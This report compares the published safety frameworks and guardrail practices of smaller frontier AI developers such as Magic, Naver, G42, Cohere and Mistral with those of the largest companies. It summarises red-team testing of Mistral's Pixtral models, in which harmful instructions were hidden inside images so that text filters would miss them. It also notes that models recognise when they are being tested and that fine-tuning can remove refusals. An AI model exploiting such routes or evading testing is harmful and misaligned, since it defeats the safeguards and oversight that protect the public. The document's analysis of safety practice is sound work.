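# Safety practices of smaller frontier AI developers compared with the largest companies

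## Which developers count as smaller, and what they promised at Seoul

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Others train the same kind of model with fewer resources: Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, xAI and Magic in the United States, Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in China.

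Researchers and governments fear that the most capable models could help people build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or could escape human control. These dangers depend on what a model can do and how its developer releases it. The developer's size matters less directly, through the staff and money it has for testing and protection. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, large and small companies signed the same set of promises about how they would handle such models, which makes it possible to compare companies that otherwise have little in common.

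### Weights, guardrails and thresholds

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers under their control and sell access, so they can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Mistral releases many of its models as open-weight, meaning anyone may download the weights. Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet* describes the commercial appeal to a bank or a ministry, which can adapt the model and run it on its own machines without handing its data to anyone. The drawback is that a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

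Guardrails are measures against harmful use, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. The developer's filters and monitoring don't apply when someone runs downloaded weights, though the user can choose to install equivalents. A user with some skill can also train the model to stop refusing.

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. Testers may compare the model's answers to hard biology questions with those of specialists, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much access to the model helps novices. Anthropic ran such a trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and also tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation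 that measures what AI models can do. Testers also have to draw out a model's full abilities, which specialists call elicitation, because a weak attempt makes the model look safer than it is.

A threshold is a level of capability or risk, stated in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for, where it sets its thresholds, and what it will do when a model reaches one. A model card is a document released with each model that describes its abilities, tests and limits. Long model cards are called system cards. Outsiders can check the promises in a company's framework against its model cards.

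### Measures of size

Whether Mistral counts as small depends on the comparison. In September 2026 the three-year-old company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Mistral called it the largest equity fundraising by a European technology company. Two months later Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market worth roughly $1.75 trillion, about 70 times Mistral's valuation, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

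Revenue follows a similar pattern. Mistral expects its annual recurring revenue to pass $1 billion in 2026, while Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to the company filing cited in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is harder to compare, but spending on data centres gives a rough idea. Mistral borrowed $830 million for a site outside Paris and committed €1.2 billion to another in Sweden. Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion.

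These gaps are recent, though. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, so in the year it signed the Seoul commitments it earned less than half of what Mistral expects for 2026. Staff numbers were even closer. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, apparently from late 2023, lists 300 people at Anthropic, 275 at Cohere and 770 at OpenAI. By then Anthropic had published the first safety framework of any developer, in September 2023. That a company of about 300 people could write one weakens the excuse that small firms have too few staff to do so. Anthropic had raised far more money than Cohere, however, with more than $7 billion to Cohere's $435 million, according to Pasricha.

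xAI fits the scale badly. Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok chatbot, raised funds at a valuation of $230 billion in January 2026. The next month Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it, in a deal that the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX combines with xAI at a $1.25-trillion valuation* (2026) named for the worth of the combined firm. At the time xAI was spending about $1 billion a month and had almost no direct revenue, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*. By valuation, then, it was about ten times the size of today's Mistral, and by revenue it barely registered. It took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported, and its parent was worth close to $1.95 trillion that November.

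Naver and G42 are hard to classify for the opposite reason. Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine, and G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group with a wide range of businesses. Neither is a startup, but both are minor developers of frontier models compared with OpenAI or Google, and the wider group's resources are a poor guide to how many people work on the safety of its models.

No single number cleanly separates smaller developers from larger ones, so the rest of this report uses "smaller developer" to mean a frontier developer other than OpenAI, Anthropic and the big technology companies, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Naver and G42 count as smaller because of their position in model-building. xAI also counts, but it is a borderline case. It made its promises as a young startup, but it has had a very rich parent since February 2026, and even before then a shortage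 of money can explain little of its conduct.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, days before the follow-up summit opened in Paris (MLex, 2025).

| | Signed May 2024 | Joined February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest developers and big technology companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics | Nvidia |
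| Smaller developers | Cohere, G42, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax |

The Technology Innovation Institute is an Abu Dhabi research body that built the Falcon models, and Inflection AI is an American startup. Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the first list. Among the companies that joined later, MiniMax makes general models and chatbots that play characters, 01.AI is the investor Kai-Fu Lee's company, and Magic hopes to reach human-level AI by automating programming and research. DeepSeek and Moonshot appear on neither list, so they made no promise at Seoul to publish a safety framework.

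AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text from a public database of AI policy, records each company's main commitment, which was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit in France. The deadline was 10 February 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs then set out what the companies would do and explain.

The companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. An assessment should cover what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work. The companies also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They would explain their choice of thresholds, illustrate them with specific examples, and monitor how close each model came to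 them. They would describe how they planned to keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or securing its unreleased weights, and set out in advance what they would do if a model reached one.

That last paragraph contains the hardest promise in the document. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The word "develop" extends the promise to training, so a company that finished such a model and then shelved it would meet only half of the promise.

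In the remaining paragraphs, the companies promised to assign responsibility and sufficient resources for meeting these commitments, and to be publicly transparent about how they do so. They could withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they would still share these with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models. Separately, they affirmed a list of current good practices. These include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and public reporting of what each model can and cannot do, which amounts to a promise of model cards.

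The commitments are the same for companies of every size. Magic took on the same duties as Google, and the four companies that signed late had a weekend to meet the deadline. However, each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments only where appropriate, and no regulator enforces them. Signatories may also let their approach "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly.

The definition of frontier AI leaves even more room for interpretation. The promises cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a strict reading, a company whose best model is a year behind OpenAI's has no frontier models, so the promises don't apply to it. That reading would benefit several smaller developers, but it is hard to reconcile with the deadline for publishing a framework, which applied regardless of what a signatory's models could do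 by then. A company that thought itself exempt also had little reason to sign.

The Seoul commitments also suit closed models better than open ones. The security promise covers only unreleased weights, so it no longer applies once a company publishes them. Publishing also ends the developer's chance to tighten its own filters after the first reports of misuse. An open-weight developer therefore has to rely almost entirely on its assessment before release.

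Commentators immediately disagreed about the value of the commitments. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but wanted regulation as well. Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop saw a "classic case of empty promises". The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) was less dismissive, noting that voluntary pledges have long been used in governance and that it was significant that Chinese and American companies had made the same one. By December 2025, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories, so the pledge had been partly honoured.

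### The largest companies as a yardstick

Only three of the sixteen first signatories had published detailed frameworks before they signed, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024): Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR drew its list of common elements from those three frameworks. The December 2025 edition lists nine, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting release and training, full elicitation of model capabilities in tests, and some form of oversight. All three companies cover all nine, which is unsurprising because the list was based on their frameworks, but it does make their practice the obvious benchmark for smaller developers.

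OpenAI tests for biological and chemical danger, cyberattack, and the ability of AI to improve itself. It will not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at the next level, "Critical", it requires safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend. The version of Anthropic's framework that METR examined distinguished between a model that significantly helps people with a basic technical background to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction and one that substantially helps a state programme. Anthropic has since replaced that version.

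Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because these tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also warn that reliable testing has become harder, as models more often recognise when they are being tested. Part of the practice is now law in California, where Senate Bill 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework.

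In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that four of the largest companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute grades AI companies on safety and has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, but anyone can check the finding by comparing the companies' published policies with earlier versions. The Axios summary does not specify which companies weakened a commitment and which dropped one. When large developers weaken their policies, the gap between them and smaller developers can shrink without any smaller developer doing more.

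Mistral told Axios that the institute's assessment method penalises open models, whose users can build in the controls they need, and that it is also dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. This is a serious argument about who should control the safeguards, but a weaker one against the promise to publish a framework, which Mistral made when it was already releasing open weights.

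## The safety frameworks of Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere

Ten months after the Seoul deadline, six signatories, all smaller developers, had no safety framework in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the published documents. They were Mistral, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR also left IBM out of its count of twelve because IBM had only summarised how it already governs AI, and Samsung because its framework was for AI that runs on its own devices.

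By December 2025, seven of the nine large signatories had published a framework, compared with five of the eleven smaller ones (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and xAI). METR's list gives a date of last update for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere had not updated their frameworks since first publishing them, and neither had Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Naver issued a second version in July 2026.

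Cohere counts the same as Anthropic in this total, though their documents have little in common. This report discusses xAI's framework later, with the rest of that company's record. The other four small companies each had a different idea of what a framework is for.

### Magic's coding trigger

Magic wrote its *AGI Readiness Policy* in 2024, months before it joined the Seoul commitments. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) In the passages that METR quotes, Magic names four threats: cyberattacks, automated AI research, "potentially" biological weapons, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across servers and keeps itself running. For each threat, it describes a level of ability that would call for strong safeguards, but says these levels are illustrative.

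Magic sets a high threshold for biology. A model reaches it if it could enable a non-expert to synthesise a viable pandemic agent or an expert to synthesise a new biological threat. A model that could help a novice make a nerve agent, or anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person, might reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for known chemical and biological threats without clearly reaching Magic's.

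Magic had no detailed tests for these levels when it wrote the policy. It promised to develop them, with advice from experts, before deploying frontier coding models, and it chose a score on LiveCodeBench to determine when they would be needed. Once a model solves more than 50% of the problems at the end of a training run, Magic must have a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* lists 1,055 competitive programming problems. The model writes a program for each one, and the answer counts only if the program produces the expected output on the problem's test cases.

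METR used the same reasoning in a template it wrote for developers behind the frontier. Under the template, a company runs cheap evaluations while its models are substantially behind the best, and adds thorough evaluations and safeguards once they no longer are. A small company therefore doesn't have to pay biologists to test a model that fails most programming puzzles. A coding score also suits Magic better than it would suit most developers, because Magic focuses on automated programming.

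For example, if Magic trains a model that solves 549 of the 1,055 problems (52%), the engineers report the score to the company's leadership and board. Magic must then halt further development unless it has working evaluations for its threat models, and can resume once they are ready. The policy would require none of this if the model solved 520 problems (49%).

Suppose next that the evaluations exist, and that the model reaches the level for biology but stays below those for cyberattack, AI research and replication. Magic must then protect the weights more strictly and add safeguards to the product it deploys. If those safeguards work only some of the time, it is unclear whether Magic may still release the model, because METR found conditions in the policy for halting development but none for halting deployment. The Seoul commitments are stricter and rule out both developing and deploying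 the model in such a case.

Magic's procedure depends on an accurate coding score to trigger it, but METR does not credit the company with a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests. If a team gave the model one attempt at each problem when several would have raised the result, it could record 48% for a model capable of 55% and not trigger the procedure. A coding score also does not measure knowledge of biology, so a model could become useful for work on pathogens before it reaches the threshold.

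By mid-2026 the 50% threshold was also out of date. Microsoft AI (2026) reported that MAI-Thinking-1, which it describes only as among the strongest models of similar size, scored 87.7% on a recent edition of LiveCodeBench. The problems differ from those of 2024, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but almost any coding model that Magic could sell today would probably exceed 50%. The rule still has a use, because Magic cannot build a competitive model and keep its word without running the evaluations it promised in 2024.

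### Naver's quarterly review and its replacement

In its August 2024 framework, Naver (2024) set a goal of assessing its frontier systems every three months, whether or not a launch was near, and sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. A sixfold gain has no obvious meaning on a test with a top mark of 100%, but Naver observed that performance usually rises with a model's size, so the amount of computing can serve as an indicator. For example, if Naver assessed one model in January and by February had trained another with six times the computing, it would assess the new one at once instead of waiting until April.

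Testing at a fixed interval has an advantage over testing at launch because it covers models that a company uses internally and improvements that arrive gradually. It also catches some of the gains from better data or training methods that the compute rule misses.

The quarterly review was meant to detect loss of control, which Naver defined as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". Few companies had included this risk in their frameworks by 2024. But Naver didn't specify a test for it or a result that would require the company to act, so METR credits Naver with an evaluation schedule but no capability thresholds.

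For misuse, such as the development of biochemical weapons, Naver had firmer rules. It sorted systems by their purpose and by how much they needed safeguards:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General use | Release, then monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| Special use | Open to authorised users only | Do not release |

Naver would not release a special-use system, such as a tool for developing biochemical materials, if it also had a high need for safeguards. It would release a general chatbot after blocking the special-use abilities. Staff at Naver's Future AI Center discussed the risks, a working group chose which ones to raise, and the board made the final decision through its risk management committee. Naver therefore made these decisions at a higher level than Cohere, where one executive decides.

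Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) drops most of this. The company now calls the earlier document a beta version and has rebuilt its approach around services rather than models. Its reasons are that it is putting AI into search, shopping and other products, that it often combines its own models with outside ones, and that a South Korean law on AI took effect in January 2026. According to Edaily, a South Korean news outlet, the new framework covers every stage from a service's launch to its operation.

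Naver now groups risks by whom they affect (users, the public or the "AI service ecosystem") and by what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value or fair treatment). It then considers whether a service falls in a special domain, one where South Korean law recognises high-impact AI, and how much harm the service could do. A high-impact service in a special domain gets an impact assessment before launch and safety evaluations afterwards. A narrow, low-impact service gets suitable safety measures before launch and fixes afterwards.

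The new version no longer includes the scale for loss of control, the three-month review or the sixfold rule. It also omits the example of biochemical weapons and the category of systems that Naver will not release. Naver says it will determine whether each service meets its safety standards, but does not say what happens if one fails.

Version 2.0 of Naver's framework is probably more useful than the old one for a shopping assistant with millions of users. Naver also strengthened its safety organisation in March 2026 by setting up an AI Safety Center, which supports the teams running each service, while the board keeps the final decision. However, version 2.0 is a weaker response to the Seoul commitments. Signatories may change their approach if they explain why, and Naver explains its turn towards services but not why it dropped loss of control. Relying on outside models could justify some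 of the change, because their developers can test for severe risks themselves, but Naver still develops its own models.

Meta, by contrast, added loss of control to the second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The first version covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

### G42's levels of protection

G42 published its framework in February 2025, days before the deadline. Of the four frameworks, it looks the most like those of the largest companies. G42 says it had help from METR and from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

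G42's framework initially covers two dangers, biological weapons and automated cyberattacks. A model crosses the biology threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory experience in the subject to develop a biological weapon, or if it could help design new weapons with substantially greater potential for damage. This threshold is closer to OpenAI's than Magic's is, since it doesn't require a pandemic agent. In its press release, G42 also promised clear thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks", but its summary page lists autonomous operation and manipulation only as potential future additions.

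G42 evaluates models throughout their development and use. As a model becomes more dangerous, the company applies stronger measures from two ladders, each with four levels:

| Level | Against misuse | Against theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | None that rule out open release |
| 2 | Live monitoring, filtering of prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls, attack simulations |
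| 3 | Red-teaming, adversarial tests, release in phases | Encryption, access that needs several people's approval |
| 4 | Maximum safety protocols | Maximum security |

G42's framework makes it easier than most to work out which models cannot have open weights. Its lowest security level allows open release, but its second level of protection against misuse requires live monitoring. A model that needs that protection therefore cannot have open weights, even if theft is not a concern.

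If a model approaches a threshold, G42 will add safeguards, change the system's behaviour or limit deployment, according to Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. METR says the framework also sets conditions for halting both deployment and development. A governance board makes these decisions, and its four named members all hold posts at G42: the chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, who leads it, and the heads of technology risk, legal affairs and responsible AI. In The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025), the company says that outside safety experts will contribute to its risk analysis. It also promised yearly external reviews and a public transparency report. Those promises matter more at G42 than they would if the board had independent directors, because without outside review the same managers would write, apply and check the rules.

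G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases. The first six months were for setting up governance and basic security, the next six for expanding testing and monitoring, and the time after that for continuous improvement. On that schedule, all the main parts should have been working by February 2026. The annual reports are the best place to check this, since they should show which models the board reviewed and what level it assigned to each.

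G42's framework gets full marks on METR's checklist, partly because METR helped to write it. The result is still evidence that smaller companies can produce a complete framework. METR offers the same help to any frontier developer and publishes example drafts that companies can adapt.

### Cohere's case for business risks

Cohere, which sells AI to companies and governments, rejected the idea that a safety framework should focus on catastrophic risks. "We are not focused on speculative risks," Cohere (2025) wrote when it announced *The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*. It described the framework as one of its responses to the Seoul commitments.

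Cohere's framework (2025) covers malicious use, such as writing malware, and harm from ordinary use, such as an inaccurate answer that hurts someone. Cohere rates four examples by likelihood and severity. The risk that a model discriminates when it summarises job applicants' CVs is high on both, and insecure code is medium to high on both. Cohere considers stories about child sexual abuse and code for spreading malware severe but unlikely in a business setting, because employers control how staff use their systems.

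One of Cohere's two reasons for this choice of risks is that the same model poses different dangers inside a bank than in a public chatbot. Cohere accepts that its ratings would change if it ran a consumer service. Its customers want a model that does not leak data, break the law or refuse reasonable requests, and Cohere can measure these problems. A bank that uses a model to screen thousands of job applicants is far more likely to have a problem with discrimination than with bioweapons, yet most of the twelve frameworks leave discrimination out.

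Cohere's other reason is that it considers research on catastrophic risks immature and often unclear about how harm would come about. It says that studies of biological weapons look at access to information but neglect the other steps an attacker must complete, and that they do not systematically compare a language model with other sources, such as the internet. Cohere therefore limits itself to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

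Cohere's criticism of the evidence is valid for much of the early research, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out the thresholds. OpenAI defines its "High" level for biology and chemistry by comparison with the tools available in 2021. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes in its March 2025 edition, compared an attacker using the model with one who had 2023-level online resources, and assumed that the attacker had funding and up to a year. Both companies had included the comparison that Cohere found missing. Anthropic's uplift trials with novices also tested more than a model's ability to recite facts. In 2025, several developers took precautions when their tests could not rule out real help to novices. This also counts against Cohere's position, though most of that evidence came after Cohere wrote.

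Cohere's table is also hard to reconcile with the company's argument. The table includes malware and child abuse material despite their low likelihood, because the harm would be so severe. The same reasoning applies to biological weapons, unless the evidence is too poor for even a rough estimate.

The argument from context depends on who uses the models. Cohere has published the weights of several of them, and people who download those have no employer supervising their use. Cohere monitors for abuse where it can see how people use its models, but in private installations it has no access to customer data and leaves monitoring to the customer. It therefore cannot fully observe the employer's controls, on which the low likelihood ratings depend.

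Before major releases, Cohere hires outside specialists to try to break into the software packages that contain its models. It also tests models throughout development and lets customers choose a strict mode that blocks profanity, explicit content and violence. Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed Cohere's framework. Cohere's measures probably protect against data theft from a bank's AI system better than anything in Magic's policy.

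Cohere's rule for release is the greater difficulty. The company considers a model safe to launch when tests show "no significant regressions" from its previous models, a standard it calls its bright line. The chief scientist makes the final decision with authority from the chief executive. This standard can catch a model that has become more biased or easier to attack, but not one that poses a new danger, because the tests compare only what Cohere already measures. If a new model could help a novice make a weapon and the previous one could not, it would still pass as long as its bias and security scores held steady.

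Cohere's framework sets no level of danger at which the company would stop training or withhold a model. The Seoul commitments required signatories to set thresholds for severe risks, but Cohere published a security policy for businesses. In February 2025, Cohere called the policy its first published version and promised updates, but METR's list showed none by December.

### Small and large frameworks compared

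METR's comparison of December 2025 records which of its nine common elements appear in each of the twelve frameworks. Counted company by company, it gives these totals:

| Developer | Elements | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft | 9 | None |
| G42 | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment; full elicitation |
| xAI | 6 | Halting development; full elicitation; timing of evaluations |
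| Naver (2024 version) | 5 | Thresholds; weight security; halting development; full elicitation |
| Nvidia | 5 | Thresholds; halting deployment; full elicitation; timing of evaluations |
| Cohere | 4 | Thresholds; halting deployment; halting development; full elicitation; timing of evaluations |

The seven large companies average 8.3 elements and the five smaller ones 6.2. Size explains only part of this difference, since G42 matches Anthropic, while Nvidia, which has far more money than any of the smaller developers, ties with Naver. METR notes that Nvidia and Cohere, which both have low totals, emphasise risks specific to a particular use over catastrophic ones. Both companies also sell mainly to other businesses, so a company's customers may shape its framework as much as its size does.

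The clearest difference is in elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. Six of the seven large companies commit to it, but among the smaller developers only G42 does. Thorough elicitation takes skilled people and a lot of computing, so one would expect developers with few staff to fall short here. The omission is serious because a weak test can fail to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

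However, METR's list does not measure how strong a framework is, and it depends on judgement. In March 2025 METR credited Cohere and Nvidia with three elements each. By December it credited Cohere with four and Nvidia with five, though it recorded no update to either framework. A difference of one or two elements between companies therefore means little.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working for SaferAI, tried to measure the strength of the frameworks. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria and supported each score with quotations and reasons. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, which have decades of experience managing severe risks.

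Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median company scored 18%. To find out how much better a company could do with methods already in use, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any of the twelve had earned on each criterion and combined them. A company that adopted every one of these leading practices would score 54%, three times the median. The scores fall into four dimensions:

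| Dimension | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The first dimension covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Analysis covers how much risk the company will accept and the measurements that show when it has reached that limit. Treatment covers the safeguards, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

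Governance has the widest gap between ordinary and best practice. Smaller developers could also catch up most cheaply here, because appointing someone to challenge the chief executive doesn't require a large computing budget. Most of the large companies haven't appointed one either. The median score for having a senior risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without much detail, and the rest scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

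Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because most use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. For loss of control, companies tended to describe research plans instead of the safeguards the criteria required.

Both the largest AI companies and the smaller ones have weak safety frameworks compared with a nuclear operator, and the gap between the two groups is smaller than the shortfall they share. Cohere scores 26 percentage points below Anthropic, but Anthropic falls 66 points short of the full standard. Only five of the twelve companies are smaller developers, so at least one large company must also rank in the bottom half.

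One objection to the standard is that nuclear engineers can draw on decades of operating experience, while AI developers are trying to anticipate abilities that no model has yet shown. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that a written commitment may not match what a company does. G42's scores call for extra caution because SaferAI helped draft G42's framework. Cohere came last partly because it chose to write about different risks, which was bound to lower its score under these criteria.

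Companies also keep changing the documents behind these scores. Naver and Anthropic have replaced the versions that the researchers graded. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that many companies leave themselves discretion with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

The law may encourage vague commitments. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company worried about fines has a reason to prefer a promise to act "as appropriate", which is almost impossible to break, to a numerical trigger like Magic's, which is easy to enforce because anyone with the score can tell whether the company has passed it.

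## Default guardrails at Mistral and other open-weight startups

METR's list of safety frameworks included none from Mistral in December 2025, so the company's releases are the best evidence of how it handles risk. Its first model came with no moderation. Three years later, it kept Mistral Large 4 on its own monitored service for three weeks before publishing the weights. In both cases, whoever downloaded the model decided which guardrails to use.

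### From Mistral 7B to a moderation service

Mistral dates its first model, Mistral 7B, to 27 September 2023, when the company was five months old. The model had about seven billion weights, few enough to run on a good home computer, and its licence allowed almost any use. One version, Mistral 7B Instruct, could follow instructions like a chatbot. Mistral said in its announcement that this version had no moderation mechanism, and that the company looked forward to working with the community on ways to make the model respect guardrails.

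Mistral called the Instruct version a quick demonstration that developers could easily adapt the underlying model. Its founders also made a political case for open release, arguing that community-backed development was the surest way to fight censorship and bias, and that open models would offer an alternative to an oligopoly of AI companies. These reasons for publishing weights don't explain why the chatbot version had no guardrails. Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 chat models two months earlier, after training them to refuse harmful requests.

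Mistral soon showed that it could have added some protection with little effort. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang et al., 2023), the paper that followed the release, describes a short safety prompt that developers can place before the user's message to tell the model to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. With this prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in Mistral's test, while its average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of ten, fell from 6.84 to 6.58. Mistral was already as worried about needless refusals as about harmful answers, and the paper notes that the model would still explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, while Llama 2 refused.

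The safety prompt cost almost nothing to write or run, so a lack of money cannot explain why Mistral left it off by default. On Mistral's paid service, developers had to turn the prompt on with a setting called safe_prompt. Mistral's *Changelog* records that the instructions had wrongly called this setting safe_mode, and that until 11 January 2024 the service ignored unrecognised settings without reporting an error. A developer who followed those instructions would have had no safety prompt and no warning that it was missing.

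In November 2024, Mistral added a moderation service, a separate model that labels harmful text so that a developer can block it. In March 2026, it released a new version and let customers attach their own guardrails to a particular AI agent or a single request. Mistral has also built Shieldstral, a classifier that checks text or images against a policy the developer supplies in ordinary language, such as a strict standard for advertisements. According to SiliconANGLE, it can distinguish between closely related policies, such as one on malware and one on cybersecurity.

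Moderation of this kind can work well. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, rated the November 2024 version of Mistral Large "Very Good" in its French-language safety test when the model ran with output moderation. That grade means the system gave fewer than half as many violating responses as a reference system. The grade applies to the model and the filter together, so a developer who uses the model without the filter cannot count on the same result.

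### Enkrypt AI's tests of Pixtral

Mistral released Pixtral 12B in September 2024 and Pixtral Large in November 2024. Both models can read images as well as text. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, an American company that sells guardrails and security testing for AI, published a report on them. Its testers wrote prompts to draw out harmful answers about child sexual exploitation and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In some prompts, they put the harmful instruction inside an image, where a text-only filter would miss it. They ran the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

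Enkrypt reported that 68% of its harmful prompts succeeded against two of Mistral's Pixtral models. It also reported that the models were 60 times more likely than two rival models to produce text related to child sexual exploitation, and 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous information about weapons. Mistral told Euronews that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety, that it was working with Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and that it would examine the results in detail.

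The 68% figure is more informative than the ratios, which depend heavily on how rarely the rivals failed. A model that is 60 times worse than a rival gives 60 harmful answers in a hundred if the rival gives one in a hundred, but only six in a hundred if the rival gives one in a thousand. None of these numbers measures how often ordinary users get harmful answers, because Enkrypt designed its prompts to break the models.

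Enkrypt also had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the continuous testing and guardrails it recommended, and it chose the prompts itself. Both are reasons to want an independent repeat of the test, though the overall finding is plausible for a company that left most filtering to its customers.

Open weights did not directly cause these failures. Enkrypt accessed Pixtral Large through Amazon's cloud service and Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own, so Amazon and Mistral could have filtered the requests.

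### The staged release of Large 4

Mistral (2025) published the weights of Mistral Large 3 when it announced the model in December 2025. It took more care with Large 4, which has about a trillion weights and unusually strong cybersecurity skills. The public preview opened on Mistral's own service on 6 October 2026. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported that the company would monitor access and automatically block malicious requests, especially those involving cyberattacks. Users of the preview therefore had some protection by default.

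Mistral opened a second, private service for leading security firms and state bodies. These partners tested the same model with limited moderation and extended cyber abilities, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. This is a sensible way to test a model that the public will soon be able to download, because testing with the usual filters shows how well the filters work, and an attacker with the weights can avoid them.

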